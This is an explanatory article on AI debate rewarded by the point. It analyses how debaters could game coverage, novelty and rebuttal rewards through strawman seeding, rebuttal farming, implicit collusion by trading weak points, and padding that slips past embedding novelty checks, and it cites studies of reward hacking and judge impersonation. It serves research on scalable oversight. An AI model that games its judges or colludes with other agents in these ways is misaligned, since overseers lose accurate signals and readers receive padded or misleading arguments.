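# Strawman seeding, rebuttal farming and padding in AI debates paid by the point

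## How AI debaters can be paid when nobody wins

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two language models argue about a question, a judge (a person, or a model weaker than the debaters) decides which of them argued better, and the debaters learn from that verdict as their reward. Questions of value or strategy often have no correct answer to check the verdict against. Some proposals therefore don't pick a winner and instead reward debaters by the point. Debaters earn rewards for raising considerations (reasons for or against an answer), for raising new ones, and for answering opposing points. They can exploit this system by raising a weak opposing point in order to refute it (strawman seeding), collecting many rebuttal rewards from easy targets (rebuttal farming), or splitting and inventing considerations to raise the count (padding).

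### Debate with a winner

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game in which two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the model trains by playing against itself. The hope is that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still tell which of two arguments holds up to criticism. OpenAI, where the three worked at the time, compared this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

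The 2018 paper supports this hope with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can directly check answers to problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. The paper also reports a small experiment in which agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

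*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later applied the idea to language models, using reading-comprehension questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each made an opening speech and then a second speech in reply, and the judge stated how confident it was in each side. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its side, so if the judge ended up 75% confident in debater A, A received 0.75 and B received 0.25. After training, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained a single model to persuade the judge with no opponent present.

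### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right answer. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explicitly required each question to have one answer that is clearly right to anyone who understands the problem. They settled on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. Several promising questions caused trouble because the researchers, while preparing the dishonest side's argument, found a reasonable case for another answer.

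In a debate over whether a city should make its buses free, two careful judges could agree on every fact about fares and passengers and still reach opposite verdicts, because one gives more weight to poorer residents' mobility and the other to the city's budget. A reward based on the verdict would train the debaters to suit one judge's weighting. The verdict is also of limited use to a city councillor, who has to make the decision and wants to see the considerations laid out.

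A contest brings out some of these considerations, since each debater has a reason to attack the other's case. But a debater rewarded for winning gains only by influencing the verdict. It has no reason to mention a drawback of its own proposal that the opponent has missed, or to raise a consideration that matters to some residents but would not sway this judge.

There is also less experimental support for debate on questions of this kind. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate improved the judge's reward labels on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They caution against assuming that the result transfers to fuzzier domains. On the question of free buses, it is unclear what the critic would have to be better at.

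### Paying for coverage, novelty and rebuttal

A coverage reward is meant to encourage completeness. It increases with each consideration in the transcript that the judge credits or, in another version, with the share of a prewritten reference list that the transcript covers. A debater who favours free buses can therefore gain something by mentioning the lost fare income, which a debater rewarded only for winning would rather leave out.

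A novelty reward gives a debater extra credit for raising a consideration that has not yet appeared in the transcript. It is meant to push debaters past the obvious points and discourage them from repeating one another. *ToMAP* (2025), which trains models to persuade an opponent, reports that its model tended to repeat its earlier turns instead of making new arguments, so the training deducted reward when the overlap exceeded a threshold of 0.1. A penalty for old material differs from a bonus for new material, but both discourage repetition.

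A debater receives a rebuttal reward each time the judge decides it has successfully answered an opposing point. The reward is meant to encourage debaters to engage with each other's arguments, because a reader who sees only two lists of considerations cannot tell which of them would hold up against a reply.

The historical case for rewarding engagement comes from Anthropic's earlier debate experiments, in which, according to its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, models failed to engage with their opponents and lacked the coherence for several rounds of argument. Anthropic then dropped the exchange and had each debater write a single statement without seeing the other's, trying to answer the most obvious objections in advance. The winning debater's reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two possible answers, and the loser received the same amount as a penalty. With the judge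 learning alongside the debaters, its accuracy on two-choice reading questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge who saw no arguments stayed near 67%. The update does not propose rewarding rebuttals, but it shows why a designer might want to, since a debater that can collect the whole reward with a strong opening statement has no separate reason to answer its opponent.

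The models in that work were versions of Claude 2, but the problem also occurs in human debaters and newer models. Barnes and colleagues had seen human debaters repeat slightly different versions of their best argument when they should have been narrowing down the disagreement. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in small open models trained to discuss questions with known answers. The agents stopped responding to one another's reasoning and gave only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded engagement directly, giving 10 for a correct answer, 5 for engagement and 3 for well-calibrated confidence. They detected engagement by looking for phrases such as "I agree" or "skeptical". This is a crude way to reward rebuttals, because an agent can earn the reward by using such a phrase without making a real reply.

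More rebuttal may not make a debate better. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit at test time came from the critic's opening stance, and that the rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. A councillor reading about free buses may still value the replies, and an experiment on judge accuracy cannot settle whether readers do.

The closest published proposal to a rebuttal reward is an online essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In its game, a debater gains 1 point for an answer that seems to the judge to defeat the previous argument, and loses 2 points when its own argument is defeated. The points add up over the debate, and there is no overall winner. If the penalty were only 1 point, a debater who had just lost a point would always do better to win it back with a dishonest reply, because the debate might end before the opponent answered it. The 2-point penalty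 is supposed to make honest concession the better choice.

The essay also discusses an objection from another researcher, Vojtech Kovarik, that any departure from fully opposed incentives gives the debaters a reason to overlook each other's flaws. Its author agreed that the concern was serious and, after further discussion, conceded that the essay offered little argument for preferring a non-zero-sum game. The proposal does not reward coverage or novelty, and it has not been implemented.

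### A worked example: free buses

A constructed example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Debater A argues that the city should make its buses free and debater B argues that it should not. Each credited consideration pays 1, a new consideration pays a further 0.5, and each successful rebuttal pays 1. Nothing is deducted from a debater whose point has been rebutted. With *C* credited considerations, *N* of them new, and *R* successful rebuttals, the transcript earns

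*C* + 0.5*N* + *R*.

An honest transcript might run as follows.

| Debater | Contribution | Coverage | Novelty | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Access: poorer residents could travel more | 1 | 0.5 | |
| A | Car traffic: some drivers would switch to the bus | 1 | 0.5 | |
| B | Budget cost: the city would lose its fare income | 1 | 0.5 | |
| B | Crowding: buses would fill up at rush hour | 1 | 0.5 | |
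| A | Reply on budget cost: the city would also save the expense of selling and checking tickets | | | 1 |
| B | Reply on car traffic: many new passengers would otherwise have walked or cycled | | | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **2** | **2** |

The transcript scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and each debater gets 4. If A had also brought up crowding, perhaps as a sign of demand for the buses, the judge might have given the point 1 but not the extra 0.5, because crowding was already in the transcript.

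The judge also has more to decide. Picking a winner took one decision, but here the judge makes ten: whether to credit each of four considerations, whether each of them is new, and whether each of two replies succeeds. Each decision affects the debaters' pay, but none is about whether the councillor is better informed at the end.

### From pay to behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change a model's behaviour. The model writes several responses to the same question, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In one common version, each response's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four transcripts about free buses score 6, 8, 8 and 10, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the weights are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training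 makes the last transcript more likely and the first less likely. The honest transcript, which scored 8, has a weight of 0 because its score equals the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. The adjustment is the same whether the transcript that scored 10 gained its two extra points by answering access and crowding, the two considerations nobody had yet rebutted, or by making two worthless rebuttals that the judge accepted.

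Researchers can watch this happen when an answer key exists. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, reports that when a single model was trained on a judge model's scores for mathematics problems, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. A debate about free buses has no answer key, so a designer would see the pay go up and would need some other way to find out whether the transcripts had improved.

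### How direct the evidence is

As of October 2026, no published training run appears to reward debaters for coverage, novelty and rebuttals, so the evidence has to come from systems that share part of this setup.

The nearest system for rewarding coverage and novelty is in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), which trained single models to set out several defensible perspectives on a question. One part of the reward is the fraction of a human reference list that the response matches, with each item matched at most once. Another is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed, so four perspectives including one duplicate score 3/4. Training raised measured coverage. One model with three billion parameters averaged 46.7 on an automatic test, up from 27.2 when the researchers simply asked for multiple perspectives.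 The form of the reward is close to what paid debate needs, but the setting is quite different. There is no opponent or rebuttal, and the system measures uniqueness within one response, whereas a debater's novelty depends on what both sides have already said.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks off to score a text, so training a model on one closely resembles paying a debater by the point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined such training on medical and science questions and found that a stronger judge reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Here too, a single model does the writing, and someone else has set the criteria in advance. A debater paid by the point can propose new items for the judge to credit, so the rubric results probably understate how much room it has to game the scoring.

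Rewards for rebuttals have the least support. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trained a model to answer peer reviews of scientific papers, with 30% of the reward's weight on the diversity of its replies, but the reviewers chose the objections. In *MAPoRL* (2025), agents that solved problems together earned extra reward for persuading others when their own answer was correct, and increasing that reward did not improve the outcome. Neither system rewarded a model for both raising an objection and answering it.

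Debaters trained to win, like those of Arnesen and colleagues and of Google DeepMind, have the two opposing models and the judge that the other systems lack. They are the best available evidence on how debaters influence a judge under training pressure. But their debates are adversarial by design, so a debater who leaves a bad argument unanswered risks losing. The free-bus point values remove that risk. If B leaves one of A's bad arguments unanswered, B misses out on at most 1 point and loses nothing when A scores from it.

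## Raising weak opposing points in order to rebut them

Under the free-bus point values, a debater can also earn points by raising a weak objection to its own side and rebutting it. Suppose debater A, who argues for free buses, writes, "One objection is that passengers would forget how to handle money." A then replies that people would still pay for everything else they buy. The judge credits the objection as a consideration (1 point) and as a new one (0.5), and accepts the reply as a successful rebuttal (1). A earns 2.5 points, but the councillor reading the transcript has learned nothing about free buses from the exchange.

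Strawman seeding means planting a weak or distorted target like this one. Rebuttal farming means collecting pay for many rebuttals by choosing, repeating or trading easy targets. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, similarly divide the ordinary straw man into a function (refuting an opponent's position) and a form (misrepresenting it in some way). The two go together in everyday argument because a speaker who distorts a view gains little until they attack it, but in paid debate the planted objection earns 1.5 before anyone replies.

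A debater can also farm rebuttals without raising a strawman. B makes a real point that buses would fill up at rush hour, and A could answer it five times, slightly rewording the same reply that the city could run more buses. If the judge counts five successful rebuttals, A earns 5 points, compared with 4 for everything it contributed in the honest transcript.

### What each cycle earns

A silly objection and its rebuttal together earn a reward of 2.5, so five such pairs earn 12.5. The whole honest transcript earned 8, or 4 for each debater. A debater that raises and rebuts silly objections on its own exceeds that 4 with the second pair.

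A would also receive 2.5 for raising a sensible objection, such as the lost fare income, and answering it successfully. The coverage reward exists partly to encourage that kind of candour. But the silly objection is more attractive because A's reply is almost certain to succeed. Suppose the judge accepts four in ten replies to the objection about lost fare income and every reply to the one about handling money. The fare objection then earns A 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 on average, against 2.5 for the silly one. A can also keep inventing silly objections to free buses after the sensible ones run out.

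The gain depends on how much the debater is allowed to say. With a limit of three contributions each, as many as in the honest transcript, A could replace one consideration and its reply with a planted objection and a rebuttal. A would still earn 4 and have an easier job, but the councillor would lose a real consideration and a real reply. A word limit would allow more of this, since a silly objection and its rebuttal fit into two short sentences.

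A model can learn to plant weak objections without planning to. Suppose it writes four transcripts during training. Three are honest and score 8. The fourth is the same except that it happens to include one silly objection with a reply, so it scores 10.5. The average is 8.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.08. Under the training method described earlier, the fourth transcript gets a training weight of about +1.73 and each honest one gets about −0.58. Training therefore makes the planted objection more likely and the honest transcripts less likely, even though their quality hasn't changed.

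Similar behavior has already appeared in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a single model to convince a judge of its mathematics, and the model began inserting remarks in the voice of the judge or of an opposing debater, although it was arguing alone. About 90% of its answers contained such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. This shows that training can quickly teach a model to write the other side's lines when doing so helps its score. It doesn't show that the model would choose weak objections, because it earned nothing for rebuttals.

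### Distorted, poor and invented objections

Philosophers who study argument distinguish several kinds of easy target. The best known is the straw man, a distorted version of a view that somebody really holds. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Scott Aikin and John Casey, 2014) gives the example of a philosopher who suggests changing how her profession interviews job candidates. Her colleague replies that it would be a mistake to abandon the system completely, which is a much easier proposal to reject.

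A speaker uses a weak man when they correctly report and fairly refute a poor argument that the other side really makes, but treat it as the other side's best. Talisse and Aikin (2006) added the weak man to the textbook account of the straw man in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. In an example from *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, a supporter of local food gives several reasons for buying it, including that it needs less fuel for transport. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and declares the whole movement ludicrous, without mentioning the other reasons.

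A hollow man is a view that nobody holds, which the speaker invents, attributes to a vague group and then refutes. Aikin and Casey regard the phrase "some say" as the usual sign of a hollow man, because it hides the fact that there is no one to name.

In the free-bus debate, A could use all three.

| Target | What A writes | A's rebuttal | What a fact-check would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "B claims that free buses would bankrupt the city." | Fares are a small part of the city's income. | B said only that the city would lose its fare income. |
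| Weak man | "A letter in the local paper argues that people don't value what they get for free, so the buses would run empty." | Public libraries are free, and people use them. | The letter exists and says this. |
| Hollow man | "Some say that free buses would make people forget how to walk." | Passengers would still have to walk to the stop. | Nobody to ask. |

The straw man is the easiest of these to catch. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that detecting a misrepresented view requires knowing the correct version. In a debate, the correct version is often a few lines higher up, in B's own words, so a checker can compare the two. A careless judge may still miss the difference. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, found that the large language model Llama 3.1 405B stood by a correct answer in only 57.0% of cases when they used straw men to argue against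 that answer.

The weak man passes the same check, because A has reported the letter accurately and the rebuttal of it is sound. According to The Non Sequitur's *The weak man*, a post on a blog about argumentation, the fault lies in an unstated claim that the refuted reason is the only one offered. A checker who goes through the transcript sentence by sentence won't find that claim. To notice the problem, they would have to know the better objections to free buses and see that A has left them out.

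Whether a hollow man can be fact-checked depends on its wording. If A writes "some say", a checker can look for someone who says it, although failing to find anyone doesn't prove that nobody does. If A writes "one objection is", there is no claim about anyone's opinion to check. This second wording is natural in paid debate, because the coverage reward is given for considerations whether or not anybody holds them. The objection about handling money at the start of this exchange had the same form.

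The reward also depends on the kind of target. When A distorts a point that B has already made, the judge may see only a reply to B and award 1. A gets the full 2.5 only if the judge mistakes the distorted version for a new consideration. Weak men and hollow men, which are the hardest targets to catch with a fact-check, are more likely to be new to the transcript, so they are more likely to earn the coverage and novelty rewards as well.

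A judge who knows the theory of fallacies might let all this through for another reason. *Don't Feed The Trolls* argues that misrepresenting a view, picking its worst version or inventing one is fallacious only when the arguer uses the weak target to close the discussion too early or to portray the opponent as undeserving of a hearing. A debater can plant objections for points without doing either. It can discuss budget cost and crowding fairly, say nothing rude about B, and still collect 12.5 unearned points by adding five silly objections with polite replies.

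### Trading weak points

The obvious fix is a rule that a debater earns nothing for rebutting a point it raised itself. A would then get 1.5 for the objection about handling money and nothing for the reply. But each debater can still raise a weak point for the other to rebut.

| Debater | Contribution | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Free buses would put an end to road accidents | 1.5 |
| B | Reply: most accidents involve people who would go on driving | 1 |
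| B | Bus drivers would be lonely without fares to collect | 1.5 |
| A | Reply: drivers would still meet their passengers | 1 |

Each debater earns 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, the same as it would have earned by rebutting its own point before the ban. Five such exchanges earn each debater 12.5, or 25 for the transcript. The exchange also looks more respectable than before, because A argues for free buses, B argues against them, and each answers the other, as they did in the honest transcript. A rule about who may answer whom would therefore allow it.

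The debaters don't need to trust each other, or even communicate outside the transcript, because each move earns points on its own. A gets 1.5 for its weak point whether or not B answers it, and B gets 1 for answering whether or not B later plants a point in return. Trades between people, by contrast, often need an agreement because either side could take what it wants and then refuse to deliver.

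A receives the same 1.5 for a weak point as for a good one, and only B benefits when the point is easy to rebut. A still has some reason to prefer weak points, because they are easier to think of. A stronger reason comes from how developers usually train debaters. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes self-play as training in which a single model plays both roles. The two debaters then share weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions.

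If the designer trains this model on the total reward for the transcript, B's gain also counts towards A's training. With the judge from the earlier calculation, a strong or weak point earns the pair 1.5, but the reply to a strong point earns 0.4 on average, while the reply to a weak one earns 1. Training therefore favours the weak point by 0.6, and it strengthens both the planting of weak points and their rebuttal in the same weights.

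If the designer trains each role only on its own reward, the two roles are still linked, though more loosely, because the same model plays both and can do as B whatever it learns as A. Language models also tend to continue in the style of the text they read, so a debater that reads a silly point from its opponent may well write one itself. A and B would then often plant weak points in the same transcripts, and A's reward would rise in those transcripts because B's point is easy to rebut. Two separately trained models would have to develop matching habits independently.

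This argument is based on how the training works and needs an experimental test. Existing results from self-play debate don't settle it, because the usual reward is zero-sum and two debaters cannot both gain from a trade. Brown, Kirch and colleagues suspected collusion between debaters that shared weights and ruled it out, but they used such a reward.

There is better evidence that agents can reach a profitable arrangement without agreeing to it. *PROVE* (2026) studied language-model agents in a repeated game where they were supposed to see evidence before accepting. Accepting without evidence earned the most under the game's feedback, and the agents began doing so through written reflections on earlier rounds. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after a reflection that relaxed their standards, and in 11.4% after one that didn't. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's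 leading model in early 2026, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

The collusion in *PROVE* appeared late, after the agents had seen enough feedback that contradicted the rule they were meant to follow, so a short trial of paid debate might show no collusion. The comparison with debate is imperfect because these agents learned from notes on past rounds, without any change to their weights. But *PROVE* treats the collusion as a normal response to the reward, not a malfunction, and the same reasoning applies to two debaters who each earn 2.5 from an exchange of weak points.

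### A reward that pays on every lap

Reinforcement learning has a well-known example of the same fault. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A learner rewarded only on arrival may take a very long time to arrive even once, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise riding away from it. The rider rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting reward while approaching the goal and losing nothing while moving away.

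Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step costs 1, and reaching the goal pays 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so the rider earns 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this without limit. After a little more than a hundred repetitions, it has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal, and each further repetition earns another 1.

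The planted objection works in the same way. Raising it takes the debate one step away from where it was, and rebutting it brings the debate back, so the councillor ends up with the same reasons for and against free buses as before. Unlike the bicycle riders, a debater is rewarded in both directions, earning 1.5 for raising the objection and another 1 for rebutting it. Randløv and Alstrøm's rider earned nothing on the way back, and Klassen's loses 1 for each backward step.

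Google DeepMind (2020) describes a similar result from a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to go in circles hitting the blocks. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to rewards that aren't potential-based. A reward is potential-based if the bonus for moving between two positions equals the difference between fixed values of those positions.

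Unlike a boat that can hit the same blocks on every lap, a debater needs a new objection each time to earn the full 2.5. If it raises the loneliness of bus drivers a second time, it loses the 0.5 novelty reward, and a careful judge won't credit the repeated consideration either. But it can switch to the loneliness of ticket inspectors, so the novelty reward slows the loop only to the extent that new silly objections are hard to find.

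### When a poor objection deserves an answer

Some weak objections belong in a debate. Suppose many residents believe what the letter in the local paper says, that people don't value what they get for free. The councillor will hear this at the next public meeting, and a short, accurate reply will be useful. *Don't Feed The Trolls* defends this use of the weak man because it can clear away poor arguments that many people accept and that take up space in the discussion. Aikin and Casey add that the speaker should not suggest that the poor argument represents the other side's best.

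Teachers often raise weak arguments in order to rebut them. In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), Brian Ribeiro asked whether his profession misrepresents debates by choosing weak opponents in its ordinary teaching. Aikin and Casey think much of this is harmless. Introductory logic books are full of arguments that few sensible people would make, because mistakes are easier to learn to spot in simple cases. Students know they are doing an exercise, but a councillor who reads that "one objection is" that people would forget how to walk isn't told that the objection was raised in order to be rebutted.

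A debater could also improve the letter's objection before answering it. A better version would be that without a fare, people would make many trips of little value, which would take up space on crowded buses. Aikin and Casey call this kind of improvement an iron man, and it often helps a discussion. But A earns 1.5 for raising either version, and its reply to the better one is less likely to succeed, so A does better to leave the objection unimproved.

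Aikin and Casey don't think every poor argument should get a serious reply, because replying takes time from clearer and more important issues and can encourage people to offer more bad arguments. They have classrooms and internet comment threads in mind, where the encouragement is attention. In AI debates rewarded by the point, the encouragement is the reward, and training directly reinforces whatever earns it.

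The letter's objection and the one about forgetting how to walk each earn 2.5 when A raises and rebuts them. Only the first is useful to the councillor, who needs to be prepared for it because many people will ask about it at the public meeting. To tell the two apart, a judge needs to know what the city's residents believe, which the transcript alone may not show.

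## Splitting one consideration into many, and inventing implausible ones

A debater can also earn more without planting any objections, by making its own case seem to contain more considerations than it does. In the honest free-bus transcript, B wrote that the city would lose its fare income and earned 1.5. B could instead write separately that fares help pay for fuel, that they help pay the drivers, and that they help pay for maintenance. If the judge credits all three as new considerations, B earns 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The councillor has learned a little about where the money goes but still has only one reason to oppose free buses, the lost fare income.

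A debater with no sensible considerations left to split can pad the transcript further by inventing far-fetched ones.

### Three ways to split

In the budget example, B divided a whole into its parts. A simpler method is to restate a point in new words. B could write that the city would lose its fare income, then add that passengers would no longer contribute to the cost of the service. B can also list instances of a general point. In the honest transcript it said that buses would fill up at rush hour, and it could repeat this for each route. In a city with twenty routes, that one remark could earn 30 points.

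A judge can reasonably reject the restatement because it tells the councillor nothing new. Parts and instances are harder to reject because each sentence about a route may be true, relevant and slightly informative. For example, the councillor may not have known that route 9 is already full at eight in the morning.

Splitting also gives the opponent more to rebut. A can now use its reply about the savings on selling and checking tickets against fuel, wages and maintenance separately, and collect 3 points instead of 1. With six new credited considerations and four successful rebuttals, the transcript earns 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, compared with 8 for the honest one. Unless the reward divides the credit for one consideration among its fragments, both debaters earn more and neither has a reason to complain.

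### When the parts deserve separate mention

Splitting a consideration sometimes helps the reader. Suppose free buses attract so many passengers that the city has to run more buses. These need more fuel, drivers and maintenance, and each raises a different problem. The city could cut the fuel bill by buying electric buses, but that wouldn't fix a shortage of qualified drivers. Training new drivers wouldn't help if the depot has no room to service more vehicles. A councillor who reads only that running costs would rise could miss both the shortage of drivers and the lack of space.

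The judge has a reason to credit the parts of an argument separately when they call for different answers. When B splits the lost fare income, one reply answers every part, because a new parking charge that raised the same sum would pay for fuel, wages and maintenance.

This test can wrongly treat unrelated objections as one, because a reply such as "the city could try it for six months first" answers almost any objection to free buses, even ones that have nothing else in common. A debater who earns 1 for every rebuttal also has a reason to make up separate replies where one would do. For example, A could answer the fuel fragment by recommending electric buses, although B's complaint was about lost fares. A judge who only counted the different replies would then conclude that B had raised several considerations. The judge has to ask whether one good reply would have been enough, whatever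 the debaters wrote.

### How a split passes a novelty check

The novelty reward should discourage splitting, because a fragment of an old point isn't new. Whether it does depends on how the designer measures novelty. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares each new contribution with every earlier one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The contribution counts as new if its highest similarity is below a threshold set by the designer.

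Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but five invented ones are enough to show the weakness. The first entry stands for the bus budget in general, and the others stand for fuel, wages, maintenance and politics. Each list is a vector of length 1 (after rounding), so the cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The threshold is 0.85.

| B's contribution | Embedding | Highest similarity to an earlier point | New? |
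|---|---|---|---|
| Fares help to pay for fuel | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) | none | Yes |
| Ticket sales cover part of the fuel bill | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.96 | No |
| Fares help to pay the drivers | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.64 | Yes |
| Fares help to pay for maintenance | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | Yes |
| A future council short of money could cut a service that has no income of its own | (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.44) | 0.72 | Yes |

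The check catches the restatement but lets the fragments through. Fuel and wages share only the budget entry, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. B can leave the connection between the fragments obvious, as long as each has enough detail of its own to keep the similarity below 0.85. Even if B had begun with the whole point, as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), each fragment would have had a similarity of 0.8 to it and still passed. B could have earned 6 points from the whole and its three parts.

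Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would reject the fragments about wages and maintenance, but also the point about a future council, which is a separate consideration that happens to concern money. No threshold works in this example, because the separate consideration is more similar to the earlier points (0.72) than the fragments are (0.64). An embedding measures whether two texts are about similar things, but the councillor needs to know whether they call for the same answer.

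The designer can instead show a judge the transcript and ask whether the new contribution repeats an earlier point. A capable judge can see that fuel and wages are two uses of the same lost fares, but the judge's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. If the designer asks only whether anyone has already mentioned drivers' wages, the correct answer is no, and B gets its 0.5. A better question is whether one reply could answer both the new point and an earlier one, though two judges may still disagree.

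There is some evidence that a language model resists padding better than a fixed formula does. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. Adding sentences with no content raised the scores on most of them, often by more than switching to a more accurate summariser did. Scores from the measure that asked GPT-4o-mini for a rating hardly changed. But these measures assess accuracy, not novelty, and the researchers chose the extra sentences themselves, whereas a debater in training would keep trying different kinds of padding and repeat whatever the judge accepted.

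### Counting only unique, informative claims

Measures of factual accuracy can have a version of this problem. A common way to check a long text, such as a biography written by a language model, is to break it into small claims and calculate its factual precision, which is the share of those claims that a reference source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *CORE* that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times.

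They also showed that a model can easily be trained to use the trick. Starting from handwritten examples about five people, they trained small models to write biographies that either stated the obvious or repeated themselves. An ordinary Mistral model with seven billion parameters had a factual precision of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the version that stated the obvious and 78.0% for the repetitive version. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious. It reached only 35.4% by repetition, perhaps because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating it can help.

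In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the falsified biographies outscored the originals.

Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before the accuracy check. It selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another, so ten copies of "Biden is a human" count at most once. A claim's weight measures how informative it is. CORE estimates how probable the claim is given facts that hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists and breathes. The weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an obvious claim weighs almost nothing and CORE can leave it out.

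With the filter in place, the ordinary Mistral model scored 49.6% on biographies, while the version that stated the obvious fell to 36.2% and the repetitive one to 21.9%. GPT-2's score fell from 82.2% to 0.68%. The falsified biographies no longer outscored the originals. In most tests the filter lowered the scores of ordinary answers by only a few points, but on medical questions the ordinary model's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

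A filter like this would stop B from restating the loss of fare income, but not from dividing it into parts. B could claim that fares help to pay the drivers and, separately, that they help to pay for fuel. Neither claim follows from the other, so both can stay. If all claims have equal weight, CORE selects the finest split available. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about a man's excellent communication and interpersonal skills, where the filter keeps the two skills as separate claims and drops the claim that combines them.

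Weighting by informativeness can reverse this, because CORE then keeps the combined claim instead of its two parts if its probability is lower than the product of theirs. In the researchers' example, a text states that a coin lands heads, that it lands tails, and that it lands both heads and tails. The combined claim is impossible, so CORE keeps it and the text scores 0% instead of 50%.

The fragments of a split consideration, by contrast, tend to be true together. Suppose losing the fares has a 0.5 probability of squeezing the fuel budget, and the same probability for wages and for maintenance. Since all three depend on whether the city replaces the money, the probability of squeezing all of them might be 0.4. The product of the separate probabilities is only 0.125, so CORE would keep the three fragments separate. The weighting merges parts that conflict, like heads and tails, but not fragments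 like these, which are the kind B would write.

A coverage reward that counts points is also easier to inflate than factual precision, because each extra fragment adds 1 to the total. Precision is the share of claims that are true, so it can't exceed 100%, and every false claim lowers it.

### Inventing far-fetched considerations

CORE gives surprising claims more weight. This does little harm in a biography, because a checker looks up each claim and a made-up one counts against the text. But in a debate about making a city's buses free, nobody can look up most claims about what would happen, so rewarding surprise would encourage debaters to invent claims.

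The novelty reward has the same effect without any such weights. Crowding is an obvious consideration, and A may well mention it before B does. If there is a 60% chance that it is already in the transcript, and the judge gives no reward for repeats, B gets an average of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for raising it. Nobody else is likely to argue that free buses would ruin the city's shoe shops because people would stop walking, so B gets the full 1.5 if the judge credits that point. B therefore does better with the shoe shop argument whenever the judge would credit it more than 40% of the time.

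A designer could account for plausibility, for instance by multiplying the reward for a point by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives the ruin of the shoe shops a 2% probability, B earns only 0.03. But invented points fail in different ways, and a low probability doesn't always make a point worthless.

Some inventions are false. If B writes that drivers in the next town went on strike over free travel, somebody can check whether they did. Other points are true but irrelevant, such as the fact that the city's buses are green. A judge can catch these by asking which answer they support, and why. Points that are merely improbable are harder to judge, because some important considerations look improbable at first.

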